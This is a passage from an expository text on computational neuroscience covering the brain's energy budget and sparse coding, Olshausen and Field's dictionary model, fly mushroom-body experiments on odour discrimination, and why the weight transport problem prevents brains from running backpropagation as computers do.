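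Energy use for housekeeping is poorly measured. Howarth and colleagues cite estimates from 25% to 50% of all energy use, which puts their predicted total for the rat cortex between 27 and 41 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements in different cortical regions range from 33 to 50. The energy budgets are therefore accurate enough to show that neural activity uses a lot of energy, but not to determine within a few per cent how many spikes the energy supply can support.

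### The most efficient share of active neurons

A limit on total energy does not by itself favour a sparse code, because a brain could also stay within the limit by having fewer neurons and using each one more. In 1996 William Levy and Robert Baxter instead asked what fraction of neurons should be active to carry the most information per unit of energy.

A simple version of their argument treats each neuron as either on or off, independently of the others. A neuron carries the most information, one bit, when it is on half the time, because its state is then hardest to predict. But if being on costs far more than being off, a lower share is more efficient. The share can't fall too far, however, because silent neurons use energy as well. Suppose an active neuron uses 100 times as much energy as a silent one:

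| Share active | Bits per neuron | Energy per neuron (silent = 1) | Bits per unit of energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 50.5 | 0.020 |
| 3.3% | 0.21 | 4.3 | 0.049 |
| 0.3% | 0.03 | 1.3 | 0.023 |

If p is the share of active neurons and r is the cost of an active neuron relative to a silent one, efficiency is highest when

p = (1 − p)ʳ

When activity and silence use the same energy, r is 1 and the best share is 50%. It falls to about 16% when r is 10, and to 3.3% when r is 100. The best share isn't very sensitive to the energy a spike uses, since halving r from 100 to 50 only raises it to 5.6%.

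Lennie estimated that a neuron uses more than 100 times as much energy to fire 10 spikes in 200 milliseconds as it does to stay at rest. Levy and Baxter's analysis implies that, at that ratio, the best share of neurons to have active at once is about 3%. A similar model by Attwell and Laughlin gave a share of 1% to 4% for a group of neurons that has to represent between 100 and 1,000 different things.

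These figures are about ten times the 0.3% that Lennie calculated for the whole cortex. Both can be right if activity is concentrated in certain regions. If 3% of the neurons in each active region fired strongly, the energy supply would support only about a tenth of the cortex at once. Lennie suggested that this is why the brain directs blood flow to particular areas, and why it needs attention to limit how much of the cortex is engaged at one time.

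The cerebellum shows how much the answer depends on the energy a silent cell uses. Its granule cells have very long axons, and Howarth and colleagues estimate that the cells use 71% of their signalling energy to maintain their resting voltage. Doubling their firing rate from 3 to 6 spikes per second would raise the signalling energy of the whole cerebellar cortex by only 17%. From these figures, a granule cell firing at 50 spikes per second would use roughly eight times as much energy as a silent one, and the formula above would give a best share of nearly one in five. Energy is therefore a weak reason to expect sparse activity in the cells where Marr and Albus predicted it. The calculation is rough because nobody has measured the average granule cell firing rate well.

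Levy and Baxter also assume that information per unit of energy is what matters. An animal that needs to react quickly or reliably might do better with a less efficient code. They compare active neurons with silent ones, which doesn't settle whether a few neurons should fire fast or many should fire slowly. If energy use depends only on the number of spikes, penalizing total activity saves energy and tends to produce many neurons firing at low rates. *Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1* instead favours a few neurons firing vigorously, on the grounds that communication between neurons uses so much energy. That reasoning would be stronger if each additional active neuron used a lot of energy regardless of how often it fired. But most of the energy use in Lennie's budget recurs with every spike, so 50 spikes from one neuron use about as much energy as one spike from each of 50 similar neurons.

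### Sending signals and computing with them

The claim about communication comes from an analysis by Levy and Victoria Calvert, who divided the brain's energy use by function, into communication and computation, instead of by cellular process. *Brain power*, a commentary on their work by Balasubramanian (2021), explains that communication moves information from one place to another without changing it, as the optic nerve does between the eye and the brain, while computation transforms inputs into an output. Levy and Calvert treat each neuron as estimating some hidden quantity from the signals it receives and encoding the estimate in the intervals between its spikes.

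Levy and Calvert's *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021) estimates that cortical computation uses only 0.1 watts, while long-distance communication, which includes action potentials and transmitter release, uses 3.5 watts, or 35 times as much. The popular figure of 20 watts refers to all the glucose energy available to the brain. An earlier version, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at a little over 20. The exact ratio is uncertain and also depends on where one draws the line between the two categories. But in both versions communication uses most of the energy, so a brain can save energy by not sending signals that carry little information.

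### What happens when energy runs short

If energy shortages make brains fire less, underfed animals should have less active brains. In *Neocortex saves energy by reducing coding precision during food scarcity*, Padamsey, Katsanevaki and colleagues (2022) studied the visual cortex of adult male mice after restricting their food for two to three weeks, until they weighed 85% of their starting weight. All the mice ate their fill before the recordings, so the results reflect lasting weight loss rather than immediate hunger.

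While the mice watched films of natural scenes, the excitatory currents in their neurons were 29% smaller than in well-fed mice, so reversing those currents took 29% less ATP. A fluorescent sensor confirmed that the cortex was using ATP more slowly. Yet the neurons fired at the same average rate as before. Their electrical resistance had risen by 22%, so a given current changed the voltage more, and their resting voltage had moved 6 to 7 millivolts closer to the firing threshold.

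These changes made the mice's vision less precise. With the resting voltage nearer the threshold, random fluctuations were more likely to trigger a spike, and neurons responded to a 32% wider range of stripe orientations. A decoder using the neurons' activity could still tell very different scenes apart, but it did worse with similar ones. In a water maze, where the mice had to swim towards one of two striped patterns to find a hidden platform, the underfed mice had trouble only when the patterns' orientations differed by less than 10 degrees, most clearly at 7.5 degrees. Giving them leptin, a hormone that falls as body fat is lost, restored both the neurons' selectivity and the decoder's accuracy without restoring the lost weight.

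The experiment supports the view that energy shapes neural codes, but the code did not become sparser. The neurons saved energy at their synapses, fired as many spikes as before, and became less selective. This shows that a brain can save energy without firing less, though a shortage lasting a few weeks can't show what evolution would favour over many generations.

Demanding mental work adds little to the brain's energy use. Jamadar and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, estimate that the brain consumes about 5% more glucose during goal-directed tasks than at rest. Most of its energy goes on maintenance and on activity that continues whatever the person is doing. This fits Lennie's account, in which a nearly constant energy supply shifts between regions. However, Lennie attributed only 13% of the cortex's energy use to the ion movements that spikes cause, so if the cortex used 5% more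 energy and all of it went on spikes, the firing rate could rise by more than a third.

Jamadar and colleagues also describe a theoretical reason why brains might not be as sparse as possible. Ongoing background activity keeps neurons close to their firing threshold, so a small amount of extra energy can quickly increase local processing. A much quieter brain would use less energy but be slow to start a new task.

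The limited energy supply explains why average firing has to be low, particularly in humans, and gives a plausible reason for having only a few per cent of neurons active in a busy region. It doesn't determine which neurons those are. If two similar neurons swapped roles, so that each fired for the things that used to drive the other, the number of spikes and the energy used would stay the same. A sparse code could therefore meet the same energy limit whether it assigned its patterns at random or in a way that a person could read.

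## What else does a sparse code do for a brain, and what does it cost?

Sparseness can help determine what each neuron responds to if the code must also represent its input accurately. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field trained a computer model on natural scenes with only those two requirements, and its units came to resemble neurons in V1, the primary visual cortex.

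### A dictionary for natural images

The model treats a small patch of an image as a weighted sum of patterns from a dictionary:

I(x, y) ≈ a₁φ₁(x, y) + a₂φ₂(x, y) + …

Here I(x, y) is the brightness of the pixel at position (x, y), each φ is a pattern the same size as the patch, and each coefficient a is the amount of that pattern in the patch. The dictionary is the same for every patch, while the coefficients change. In the comparison with the brain, each coefficient corresponds only loosely to the activity of one neuron, because a coefficient can be negative and a firing rate cannot.

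The model has to find both the dictionary and the coefficients. It does so by minimizing

E = Σ (I − Σ aᵢφᵢ)² + λ Σ S(aᵢ/σ)

The first term adds up the squared error over all the pixels. The second is a penalty on activity, where λ sets the importance of sparseness relative to accuracy and σ is a scaling constant. Olshausen and Field tried three penalty functions for S, including |x| and log(1 + x²), and got similar results. For coefficients with the same sum of squares, each function gives a lower penalty when activity is concentrated in a few of them. With log(1 + x²) and σ = 1, for example, the penalty is about 1.6 for coefficients of 2 and 0, and about 2.2 for two coefficients of 1.41.

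Learning alternates between two steps:

1. Keep the dictionary fixed and find the best coefficients for each patch. A coefficient grows if its pattern matches the patch, and shrinks if other active patterns already account for the same part of the image. The penalty pulls every coefficient towards zero.
2. Keep the coefficients fixed and adjust the dictionary. The model subtracts its reconstruction Î from the patch, then adds a little of the remaining error to each pattern in proportion to that pattern's coefficient: Δφᵢ = η × average of aᵢ(I − Î), where η is the learning rate.

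Doubling every pattern and halving every coefficient would leave the reconstruction unchanged but lower the penalty. To prevent this, Olshausen and Field continually adjusted the size of each pattern so that its coefficient kept the same variance.

They trained a dictionary of 192 patterns on patches of 16 × 16 pixels, taken from ten images of landscapes in the American northwest. The patterns began as random noise and stabilized after about 400,000 patches. By then most looked like short bars or edges, each with its own position, orientation and scale. Simple cells, a class of V1 neurons, respond to much the same things. The match was approximate, since the model's patterns were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, while those the cells respond to are about twice as long as they are wide.

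The result was persuasive because the model used no information about neurons, and earlier attempts had failed to produce a complete set of patterns with all three properties. Principal components analysis, a standard method, finds uncorrelated patterns that capture as much of the variation between images as possible. Its patterns spread across the whole patch, and most look nothing like the patterns that cortical cells prefer. The method uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, which can't fully describe an edge. Olshausen and Field also tested their model on artificial images built from known patterns, and it recovered those patterns. Sparse autoencoders, which descend from this model, depend on the same ability to recover hidden parts from their sums.

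The dictionary can also be overcomplete, meaning that it has more patterns than the input has effective dimensions (Olshausen and Field, 1997, *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*). Many sets of coefficients then reproduce the same image, and the penalty selects a sparse one.

The model left much of V1 unexplained, including neurons that prefer a particular direction of motion. Its success also didn't show that V1 uses this objective, since Olshausen and Field expected related algorithms to produce similar patterns. In 1997 Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski obtained edge-like filters by making a network's outputs as statistically independent as possible. Independence and sparseness are closely related for natural images, so we can't tell from the filters' shapes which one the cortex optimizes, if either.

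### Does the visual cortex maximize sparseness?

Berkes, White and Fiser reasoned in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex* (2009) that if V1 learns a sparse code from experience, its activity should become sparser as a young animal grows up. A sparse coding model that they trained on natural images did become sparser on all three of their measures.

Their second prediction was that light anaesthesia should make V1 less sparse, because a sparse code depends on competition between neurons. Suppose an input of 2 has to equal x₁ + 1.3x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the activities of two neurons. There are infinitely many solutions, but the sparse ones use a single neuron, with x₁ = 2 or x₂ = 1.54. To reach one of these, the neurons have to suppress each other. When the researchers weakened the connections between the model's neurons, several neurons responded to the same part of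 an image and the code became less sparse. Light anaesthesia disrupts such connections in the cortex while leaving most of the visual input intact.

The recordings went against both predictions. In 15 ferrets watching scenes from a film, V1 activity became less sparse from when their eyes opened, at about 30 days old, to adulthood. In three rats, it became sparser as the dose of anaesthetic rose. The rat result is harder to interpret than the ferret result, because anaesthesia also reduced firing overall, and neurons that seldom fire can look sparse without being selective.

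Zylberberg and DeWeese (2013) replied in *Sparse Coding Models Can Exhibit Decreasing Sparseness while Learning Sparse Codes* that the prediction about development was wrong. They used SAILnet, a model whose 250 spiking neurons adjust their own thresholds to maintain a target firing rate. The network became less sparse as it learned if its neurons started with high thresholds and strong inhibition, and sparser if they started with low thresholds and weak inhibition. Both versions ended up with similar sparseness, and their filters matched recordings from 250 macaque V1 cells equally well.

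The same was true of Olshausen and Field's program. If the dictionary starts with faint patterns, the program needs large coefficients to reconstruct an image. These are heavily penalized, so it turns off patterns that contribute little. As the patterns grow stronger, smaller coefficients are enough and more patterns become active. Starting with strong patterns reverses the trend. The final sparseness depends on the model's settings, but a researcher can choose the starting point freely.

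This reply means the ferret evidence does not refute the theory, but it also makes the theory harder to test, because an increase in sparseness would not have confirmed it either. Zylberberg and DeWeese accept that other difficulties remain. V1 neurons become more correlated as ferrets mature, whereas efficient coding theories usually expect redundancy to fall. They also conclude that a network can learn V1-like filters without actively maximizing sparseness. SAILnet only has to keep its firing at a low target rate, limit correlations and represent the image well.

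DiCarlo and Rust (2013), in *Balanced Increases in Selectivity and Tolerance Produce Constant Sparseness*, found that sparseness stays constant across successive stages of visual processing, so neurons late in the pathway respond to about as many images as early ones. Later neurons are more selective about what they respond to, but they also tolerate more variation in how it appears, and the two changes balance. The visual cortex may well use a sparse code, but there is little sign that it makes the code as sparse as possible.

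### Keeping memories apart

Sparseness may also help memory. Suppose an animal learns that stimulus A is dangerous by changing the output synapses of every neuron that A activates. If stimulus B activates some of the same neurons, it will trigger part of the response to A. When each stimulus activates a random 60% of the neurons, 60% of A's neurons also respond to B. When each activates 6%, the overlap falls to 6%. New memories then interfere less with old ones, and the same synapses can store more memories.

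Passing the input to a much larger layer of neurons, as the cerebellum does, makes some distinctions easier to learn. For example, an animal might need to avoid odour A and odour B, but not the mixture AB. An output neuron that adds up signals from an A cell and a B cell can't learn this, because if it responds to each odour alone, it will respond even more to the mixture. Adding a third cell that fires only when both odours are present solves the problem. If the three cells have weights of 1, 1 and −2, the total is 1 for A, 1 for B and 0 for AB.

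A large layer whose cells combine inputs in many different ways is likely to contain some that help distinguish a mixture from its ingredients. The output neuron then only has to adjust the strength of each input, which is what neuroscientists usually mean by a simple readout. Flies can learn this distinction. In *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations*, flies treated the mixture like its ingredients after one round of training, but chose the mixture over its ingredients after five.

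The solution in this example comes mostly from combining inputs. A cell that needs two inputs also fires less often than a cell that needs one, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit is due to sparseness itself. In their 2015 review, *Questioning the role of sparse coding in the brain*, Anton Spanne and Henrik Jörntell argue that other mechanisms can provide the fast learning and large memory capacity that researchers had credited to sparse coding alone. They propose inhibitory interneurons and silent synapses, which are contacts that transmit little or no signal. A neuron with mostly silent synapses is unaffected by most of the activity around it, even when that activity is dense.

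### Making a fly's code less sparse

Experiments that change how sparse a code is and then measure what the animal can learn provide better evidence than recordings alone. The fruit fly is well suited to such experiments. About 130 projection neurons carry odour signals to the mushroom body, a memory centre on each side of the brain, where they connect to many more Kenyon cells. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* counts 1,917 Kenyon cells on one side of one fly's brain, and almost 2,600 on each side of another's. *Sensory encoding and memory in the mushroom body* (Parnas, Manoim and Lin, 2024) describes recordings in which the average odour activated 59% of projection neurons but only 6% of Kenyon cells.

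Kenyon cells respond to few odours partly because each needs several active inputs at once and receives a different, mostly random selection of them. A single large inhibitory neuron on each side of the brain, the anterior paired lateral neuron (APL), suppresses them further. Kenyon cells excite APL, so the more active they are, the more it inhibits them. In models with firing thresholds alone, the cells tend to fall silent or fire indiscriminately. This feedback keeps the code sparse across a wide range of odours.

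A fly learns to avoid an odour when it receives an electric shock at about the time it smells the odour. The shock triggers dopamine release, which weakens the synapses from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach. A new odour that activates many of the same Kenyon cells will also make the fly turn away.

In *Sparse, Decorrelated Odor Coding in the Mushroom Body Enhances Learned Odor Discrimination*, Lin, Bygrave and colleagues (2014) tested this account by blocking APL. They used a protein that stops the neuron from releasing transmitter at 32°C but not at 21°C. Their genetic method randomly put the protein in both APL neurons, one or neither, so flies with the same genes could serve as controls. After testing, the researchers dissected all 694 flies to find out which group each belonged to.

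In a difficult task, flies chose between two mixtures of the same fruity chemicals, one in a ratio of 4:1 and the other 1:4. In an easy one, they chose between the 4:1 mixture and a very different odour, δ-decalactone. Each fly chose once, then received shocks while smelling the 4:1 mixture, and chose again five minutes later.

| | Two similar mixtures | Mixture and δ-decalactone |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between Kenyon cell responses when APL was blocked | Increased | Did not increase |
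| Learning compared with control flies at 32°C | Worse | About the same |

At 21°C, when APL was working in every fly, the groups performed equally well on both tasks. At 32°C, flies with APL blocked still performed normally on the easy task, so blocking it had not simply prevented learning. The 4:1 mixture was the punished odour in both tasks, and blocking APL made the response to it denser. But learning suffered only in the task where blocking APL also made the responses to the two odours more similar. Lin and colleagues concluded that sparseness matters here only to the extent that it keeps the codes for different odours distinct.

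They acknowledged that blocking APL might have impaired discrimination in some way unrelated to sparseness. Later work makes this less likely, because a manipulation with different side effects produced the same deficit. Parnas and colleagues report that giving each Kenyon cell more inputs also makes the cells more active and the flies worse at distinguishing similar odours.

But a small increase in activity can help. In some earlier experiments, reducing APL's production of its inhibitory transmitter improved flies' learning. When Lin and colleagues repeated this milder treatment, Kenyon cells responded slightly more but the code remained just as sparse. The extra activity may strengthen the memory signal without causing much confusion between odours. In fly larvae, *Functional architecture of reward learning in mushroom body extrinsic neurons* found that either strongly suppressing or strongly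 driving APL impaired learning about a single odour.

Researchers have since found that APL's inhibition varies across the mushroom body, rather than being uniform as they had thought. Prisco, Deimel and colleagues (2021) found in *The anterior paired lateral neuron normalizes odour-evoked activity* that APL evens out activity where signals enter the mushroom body, before the Kenyon cells fire. *Localized inhibition in the Drosophila mushroom body* shows that APL inhibits nearby Kenyon cells more strongly than distant ones, so it could affect different kinds of memory separately.

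### Learning from artificial patterns

Lin and colleagues thought a definitive test would require activating chosen groups of Kenyon cells directly, which was not yet possible. In *Induction of aversive learning through thermogenetic activation of Kenyon cell ensembles* (2014), Vasmer, Pooryasin and colleagues came close by activating random groups. They gave some Kenyon cells a channel that opens above about 25°C, so that warming the fly made those cells fire without any odour. After receiving shocks at 30°C, the flies could walk along a strip that ranged from 18°C to 35°C. They settled at a median of 23.6°C, compared with 25.1°C and 25.6°C for two groups of flies without the active channel. Ordinary flies did not learn to avoid warmth from the same training, so the flies with the active channel were apparently avoiding the activity of their own Kenyon cells.

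The number of cells seemed to matter. Flies learned when an average of 116 Kenyon cells had the channel, but showed no significant learning with 76 or 211. Vasmer and colleagues point out that 116 is about 5% of the Kenyon cells on one side of the brain, close to the share that an odour activates. The evidence for an upper limit is weak, however, so these results don't establish that evolution has found the best level of sparseness. The researchers compared each group with its own controls, and a non-significant result in one group doesn't show that it learned less than another. The flies also had only one pattern to learn, so the experiment couldn't test whether a sparser pattern is easier to distinguish from others.

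The fly experiments also help show whether sparse codes are readable. Kenyon cells have one of the best-tested sparse codes in any brain, yet an individual cell usually has no simple meaning, because it receives a largely random set of inputs. The cells that respond to a given odour also differ from fly to fly, so a dictionary of one fly's Kenyon cells would be little help in understanding another's. But Parnas and colleagues report that if two odours produce similar Kenyon cell activity in one fly, they tend to do so in others.

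Olshausen and Field's code is also sparse, but its units are much easier to describe. Their model adjusts each pattern to fit structure that recurs in natural images, and people already have words for much of that structure, such as "a vertical edge on the left". The fly's code separates odours well, but its individual cells need not correspond to anything a person could name.

### The loss of generalization

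An animal also has to recognize things it has encountered before. The same odour never produces exactly the same activity twice, and natural odours vary in composition. A code that exaggerates every small difference will exaggerate these variations too.

A simplified calculation shows the problem. Suppose an odour activates 60% of the input neurons, and each cell in the larger layer fires only if all of its inputs are active. When the same odour returns, it activates 95% of the same input neurons, while a similar odour activates 80% of them.

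| Inputs per cell | Cells that respond to the odour | Of these, share that respond when it returns | Of these, share that respond to the similar odour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 95% | 80% |
| 3 | 22% | 86% | 51% |
| 5 | 8% | 77% | 33% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 60% | 11% |

Requiring more inputs makes the code sparser and separates the two odours better, but makes the response to a single odour less repeatable. In a layer of 2,000 cells, the sparsest version would activate about 12, and about five of those would not respond to the same odour the next time. In 2013 Omri Barak, Mattia Rigotti and Stefano Fusi analysed this trade-off for neurons that combine their inputs at random, and found that sparseness controls the balance between discrimination and generalization.

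Spanne and Jörntell consider weaker generalization an especially serious drawback of sparse coding. In a Lund University statement, Jörntell called the ability to generalize the most important property for learning. The two researchers propose that a brain with silent synapses and inhibitory interneurons could use a less sparse code and still learn quickly and store many memories, and that it would generalize better. Their argument is theoretical, whereas the fly experiments show that at least one real circuit depends on a fairly sparse code.

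The level of sparseness in the fly may be a compromise. Parnas and colleagues note that if each odour activated only one Kenyon cell, the fly could represent only about 2,000 odours, and would miss an odour whenever its cell failed to respond. About 5% to 10% of Kenyon cells respond reliably to an odour, and around 20% respond only some of the time. The reliable cells are good for telling very different odours apart, but the unreliable ones may be more useful for very similar odours, because the groups of reliable cells overlap too much. Weak responses in the monkeys' V1 were also informative.

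How much a fly generalises between similar odours depends on its training and the choice it faces, as well as on how sparse its code is. Fly larvae learn to tell two similar odours apart if they receive a reward with one and then smell the other without a reward. If they smell only the rewarded odour during training, they respond to both. Adult flies can discriminate and generalise after the same training. When one of two similar odours has been paired with punishment, they tell the two apart in a direct choice, but avoid the unpunished one when the alternative is an unrelated odour. This is partly because some Kenyon cells respond when an odour begins and others when it ends, which gives the fly extra information as it crosses from one odour to the other.

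A similar trade-off applies to codes that need not be sparse. *Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex*, from 2026, contrasts two ways in which neurons might represent an object's colour and shape. In one, neurons respond to random combinations of the two, which makes it easy to distinguish particular objects but hard to apply what the animal has learned to new ones. In the other, neurons respond only to what the task requires, which has the opposite effect. A neuron that responds to colour alone would be much easier to describe than one that responds to a random combination, so the code that better separates objects may be harder to interpret.

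## Why can a brain not run backpropagation as a computer does?

When a fly learns to avoid an odour, the change happens at one set of synapses, and dopamine delivers the teaching signal directly to them. Learning is harder when several layers of neurons lie between the input and the response. *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* (Whittington and Bogacz, 2019) gives the example of a child who misnames a letter. The fault could lie in synapses in visual, associative or speech areas, or in all three. Working out which synapses should change, and by how much, is called credit assignment. Artificial networks do it by backpropagation, and a small example shows which step a brain can't copy.

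### Backpropagation by hand

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. The input is 2, and the hidden units multiply it by 0.5 and 0.75, so their totals are 1 and 1.5. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged. The output unit has no nonlinearity and simply adds up the hidden units' activity with weights of 2 and −1:

y = (2 × 1) + (−1 × 1.5) = 0.5

Suppose the correct output, t, is 1. The error is t − y = 0.5, so the output should rise. The network can raise it by changing how active the hidden units are, and the chain rule of calculus gives the direction for each one. If the quantity to minimize is half the squared error, L = ½(t − y)², the error signal δ for a hidden unit is the rate at which L falls as that unit's activity rises. This equals the output error multiplied by the unit's outgoing weight:

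δ₁ = 2 × 0.5 = 1

δ₂ = −1 × 0.5 = −0.5

Unit 1 should therefore become more active and unit 2 less active. Each weight then changes in proportion to the activity of the sending unit multiplied by the error signal of the receiving unit. With a learning rate of 0.02, the changes are:

| Connection | Sender's activity | Receiver's error signal | Change | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to unit 1 | 2 | 1 | +0.04 | 0.54 |
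| Input to unit 2 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.02 | 0.73 |
| Unit 1 to output | 1 | 0.5 | +0.01 | 2.01 |
| Unit 2 to output | 1.5 | 0.5 | +0.015 | −0.985 |

Given the same input again, the network now produces about 0.73, so the error has fallen from 0.5 to 0.27.

In a deeper network, the same step repeats from the output back to the first layer. A hidden unit that feeds several others adds up their error signals, each multiplied by the weight of the connection to that unit:

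δⱼ = f′(aⱼ) × Σₖ wₖⱼδₖ

Here wₖⱼ is the weight from unit j to unit k, aⱼ is the total input to unit j, and f′ is the slope of its nonlinearity. For a ReLU, the slope is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is silent, so a silent unit's incoming weights don't change on that example. One backward pass gives the right change for every weight in the network.

A synapse could plausibly carry out the last step, multiplying the sender's activity by the receiver's error signal, if the receiving cell had that signal. Computing the signal is the difficulty, because each hidden unit has to multiply the same output error of 0.5 by its own outgoing weight. If unit 2 used +1 instead of −1, its error signal would be +0.5, and its incoming weight would grow, pushing the output further from the target. A computer keeps all the weights in memory and can look them up during the backward sweep.

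### The weight transport problem

In a brain, the counterpart of unit 1's outgoing weight of 2 is the size of the voltage change that its spike causes in the next cell. This depends on how much transmitter the sending neuron releases and how many receptors the next cell has. A chemical synapse carries its fast signal only one way, so no equally fast signal carries the size of the voltage change back to the sending neuron. That neuron lacks this weight as well as the error that backpropagation would multiply by it.

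To run backpropagation as a computer does, a brain would need either synapses that work in reverse or a second set of synapses that exactly copies the first. Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of neural network theory, named this the weight transport problem in 1987. *Backpropagation without weight transport* (Kolen and Pollack, 1994) summarizes the objection that if the same connections compute both the activity and the errors, information has to flow both ways through a synapse. In *A Path Toward Explainable AI and Autonomous Adaptive Intelligence* (2020), Grossberg instead describes errors that travel along a separate backward path, which the forward weights have to reach although no connection carries them there.

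The 2020 article also promotes Grossberg's own alternative to backpropagation, but researchers who want to find something like backpropagation in the brain accept the same objection. *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity* (von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues, 2026) calls the algorithm "manifestly nonlocal in space and time".

Francis Crick (1989) took the criticism to a wide scientific audience in *Nature* with *The recent excitement about neural networks*, where he judged most of the new networks "unrealistic in important respects". According to Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues (2016), in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*, Crick noted that backpropagation, taken literally, seems to need information to travel rapidly back along the axon from each of the axon's synapses. Lillicrap's team showed that a network can learn without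 an exact copy of its weights, so the objection rules out the computer's procedure but not every approximation to it.

### Signals that do travel backwards

Only the fast signal at a chemical synapse is strictly one-way. Some neurons, when strongly active, release endocannabinoids, fatty molecules that drift back across the synapse and reduce the sender's release of transmitter, often for several seconds. This backward signal mainly reflects how active the receiving cell was, not whether it should have been more or less active. In the toy network, unit 1 needs a signal of 1 and unit 2 a signal of −0.5, but endocannabinoids from the output cell would tend to reduce transmitter release from both. They also act at the sender's axon terminals, whereas the error signal is needed at its incoming synapses, at the other end of the cell.

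Experiments in the 1990s found a process closer to what backpropagation needs. In work at the University of California, San Diego, information about the strength of a neuron's output connections spread back to its inputs, according to a press release carried by Newswise (1997). Such results encouraged theorists to propose that brains run backpropagation by sending signals back along axons. Lillicrap and colleagues reject this idea because later work showed that such transport is orders of magnitude slower than neural activity.

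A slow signal might be enough for the weights if they change gradually, but the errors change from one moment to the next and would still need a fast route. The slow signal would also have to keep the strengths of a cortical neuron's thousands of synapses separate, so that each could multiply the right error.

Besides running down the axon, a spike can also spread back into the cell's dendrites within milliseconds, usually weakening with distance. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026) describes how these back-propagating action potentials can combine with input arriving at the far dendrites to set off a burst of spikes. Despite the name, they don't perform backpropagation. They reach the right synapses but never cross to another cell. They can signal to unit 1's incoming synapses that unit 1 has just fired, but not that the output was too low.

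Electrical synapses would solve the copying problem. Their channels join two cells directly, so current can flow either way almost at once, and the connection is often about equally strong in both directions. However, the current pulls the two cells' voltages together, so an electrical synapse can't easily act as a negative weight like unit 2's −1. It also carries ordinary activity in both directions, which would mix with any error signal. In the adult mammalian cortex, most electrical synapses join inhibitory neurons of the same type, not the excitatory cells that link one stage of processing to the next.

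### Pairs of neurons connected both ways

Two neurons can also have a separate chemical synapse in each direction. The return synapse could carry the error, but *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* explains that its weight would have to equal that of the forward synapse. Researchers have measured how common these two-way connections are and how closely the strengths of their two synapses match.

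In *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, Song, Sjöström and colleagues (2005) recorded from up to four excitatory neurons at a time in the visual cortex of young rats. They made each cell fire and looked for a voltage change in the others. Of 4,025 pairs, 495 were connected in one direction and 218 in both. The two-way pairs were four times as common as expected by chance. Only about 12% of all possible connections existed, but 47% of those that did had a return connection.

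In these two-way pairs, the strengths of the two connections correlated at 0.36 on a logarithmic scale. The strength in one direction therefore accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the other, whereas backpropagation requires an exact match.

Even the excess of two-way pairs may not exist in every part of the human cortex. Peng and Mittermaier (2026), in *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*, review recordings from more than 1,400 excitatory neurons in temporal cortex that surgeons had removed while treating epilepsy or tumours. Two-way connections were about as common as expected by chance, and no stronger than one-way connections. They caution that differences in brain region, age and sampling may explain part of the contrast with rodents.

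Other human data suggest the opposite. *Strong and localized recurrence controls the dimensionality of neural activity*, from August 2026, reports an abundance of two-way connections in recordings from mice and humans, though only 363 of the synapses were human. *NEURD offers automated proofreading and feature extraction for connectomics* describes software for correcting wiring diagrams reconstructed from electron microscope images of mouse and human cortex. It also reports more two-way connections than in shuffled versions of the wiring. The software deletes some real connections as well as false ones, so a raw count of two-way pairs would be too low.

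Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*, analysed a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's whole brain, covering almost 128,000 neurons. About 14% of connections had a return connection, more than expected by chance even after allowing for the distance between cells. But the most common two-way pair joined an excitatory neuron to an inhibitory one, so the two connections had opposite signs. Two-way pairs of excitatory neurons were rarer than expected, and the strengths of their two connections, measured by counting synapses, were uncorrelated.

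Two-way pairs with opposite signs are also common in the mouse cortex. *Functional specificity of recurrent inhibition in visual cortex* reports that 88 of 138 tested pairs (64%) connected in both directions. Each pair consisted of an excitatory cell and a nearby inhibitory cell of one common type. A return synapse in such a pair would reverse the sign of any error it carried. A brain could correct for this if every return path reversed the sign, but cortical neurons receive input from both excitatory and inhibitory cells.

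Most of these cortical measurements also come from neighbouring cells, whereas backpropagation needs the forward and backward weights between successive stages of processing to match. Brains have many feedback connections between areas, and *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex* finds that they preferentially join neurons with similar responses. This could help an error signal reach roughly the right cells. However, similar responses don't imply equal weights, and even equal weights would diverge as the synapses changed unless some process kept the two directions aligned.

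### Other mismatches

Weight transport is only one of several ways in which backpropagation differs from what biological neurons are known to do:

- Errors can be negative, like unit 2's −0.5, but a neuron can't fire at a negative rate. A brain would have to represent the sign another way, for instance with separate groups of neurons for positive and negative errors, which is part of the method in *Diffusing Blame* (2026).
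- The algorithm has a forward phase and a backward phase. *The neural coding framework for learning generative models* points out that each neuron must wait for those ahead of it to finish their error calculations before it can adjust its own synapses. In a brain, sensory input keeps arriving.
- Backpropagation needs the activity from the forward phase, as *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) notes. In the toy network, the change to unit 1's incoming weight depends on the input having been 2, so a synapse would need some trace of that value until the error arrived.
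- The formula uses the slope of each unit's response, but a neuron that jumps from silence to a spike at a threshold has a slope of zero on either side of the threshold and no defined slope at it.
- An artificial neuron can have positive weights to some units and negative weights to others, and training can change a weight's sign. Most biological neurons are either excitatory or inhibitory and can't switch between the two in this way.

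Another common but weaker criticism is that animals have no teacher to supply the correct answer. Lillicrap's team suggests that a brain could use the difference between what it expected to perceive and what it perceived. Language models get much of their training in a similar way, by predicting the next piece of a text and comparing the prediction with the actual text.

Researchers disagree about how much of the original objection remains. Whittington and Bogacz argue that recent models "overrule the dogma" that backpropagation is too complicated for a brain. *Deep Learning without Weight Symmetry* says that theorists have partly dealt with several of the other mismatches, but describes the need for matching weights as a significant remaining limitation. The disagreement is mainly about approximations, and none of these researchers proposes that a brain looks up its forward weights as a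 computer does.

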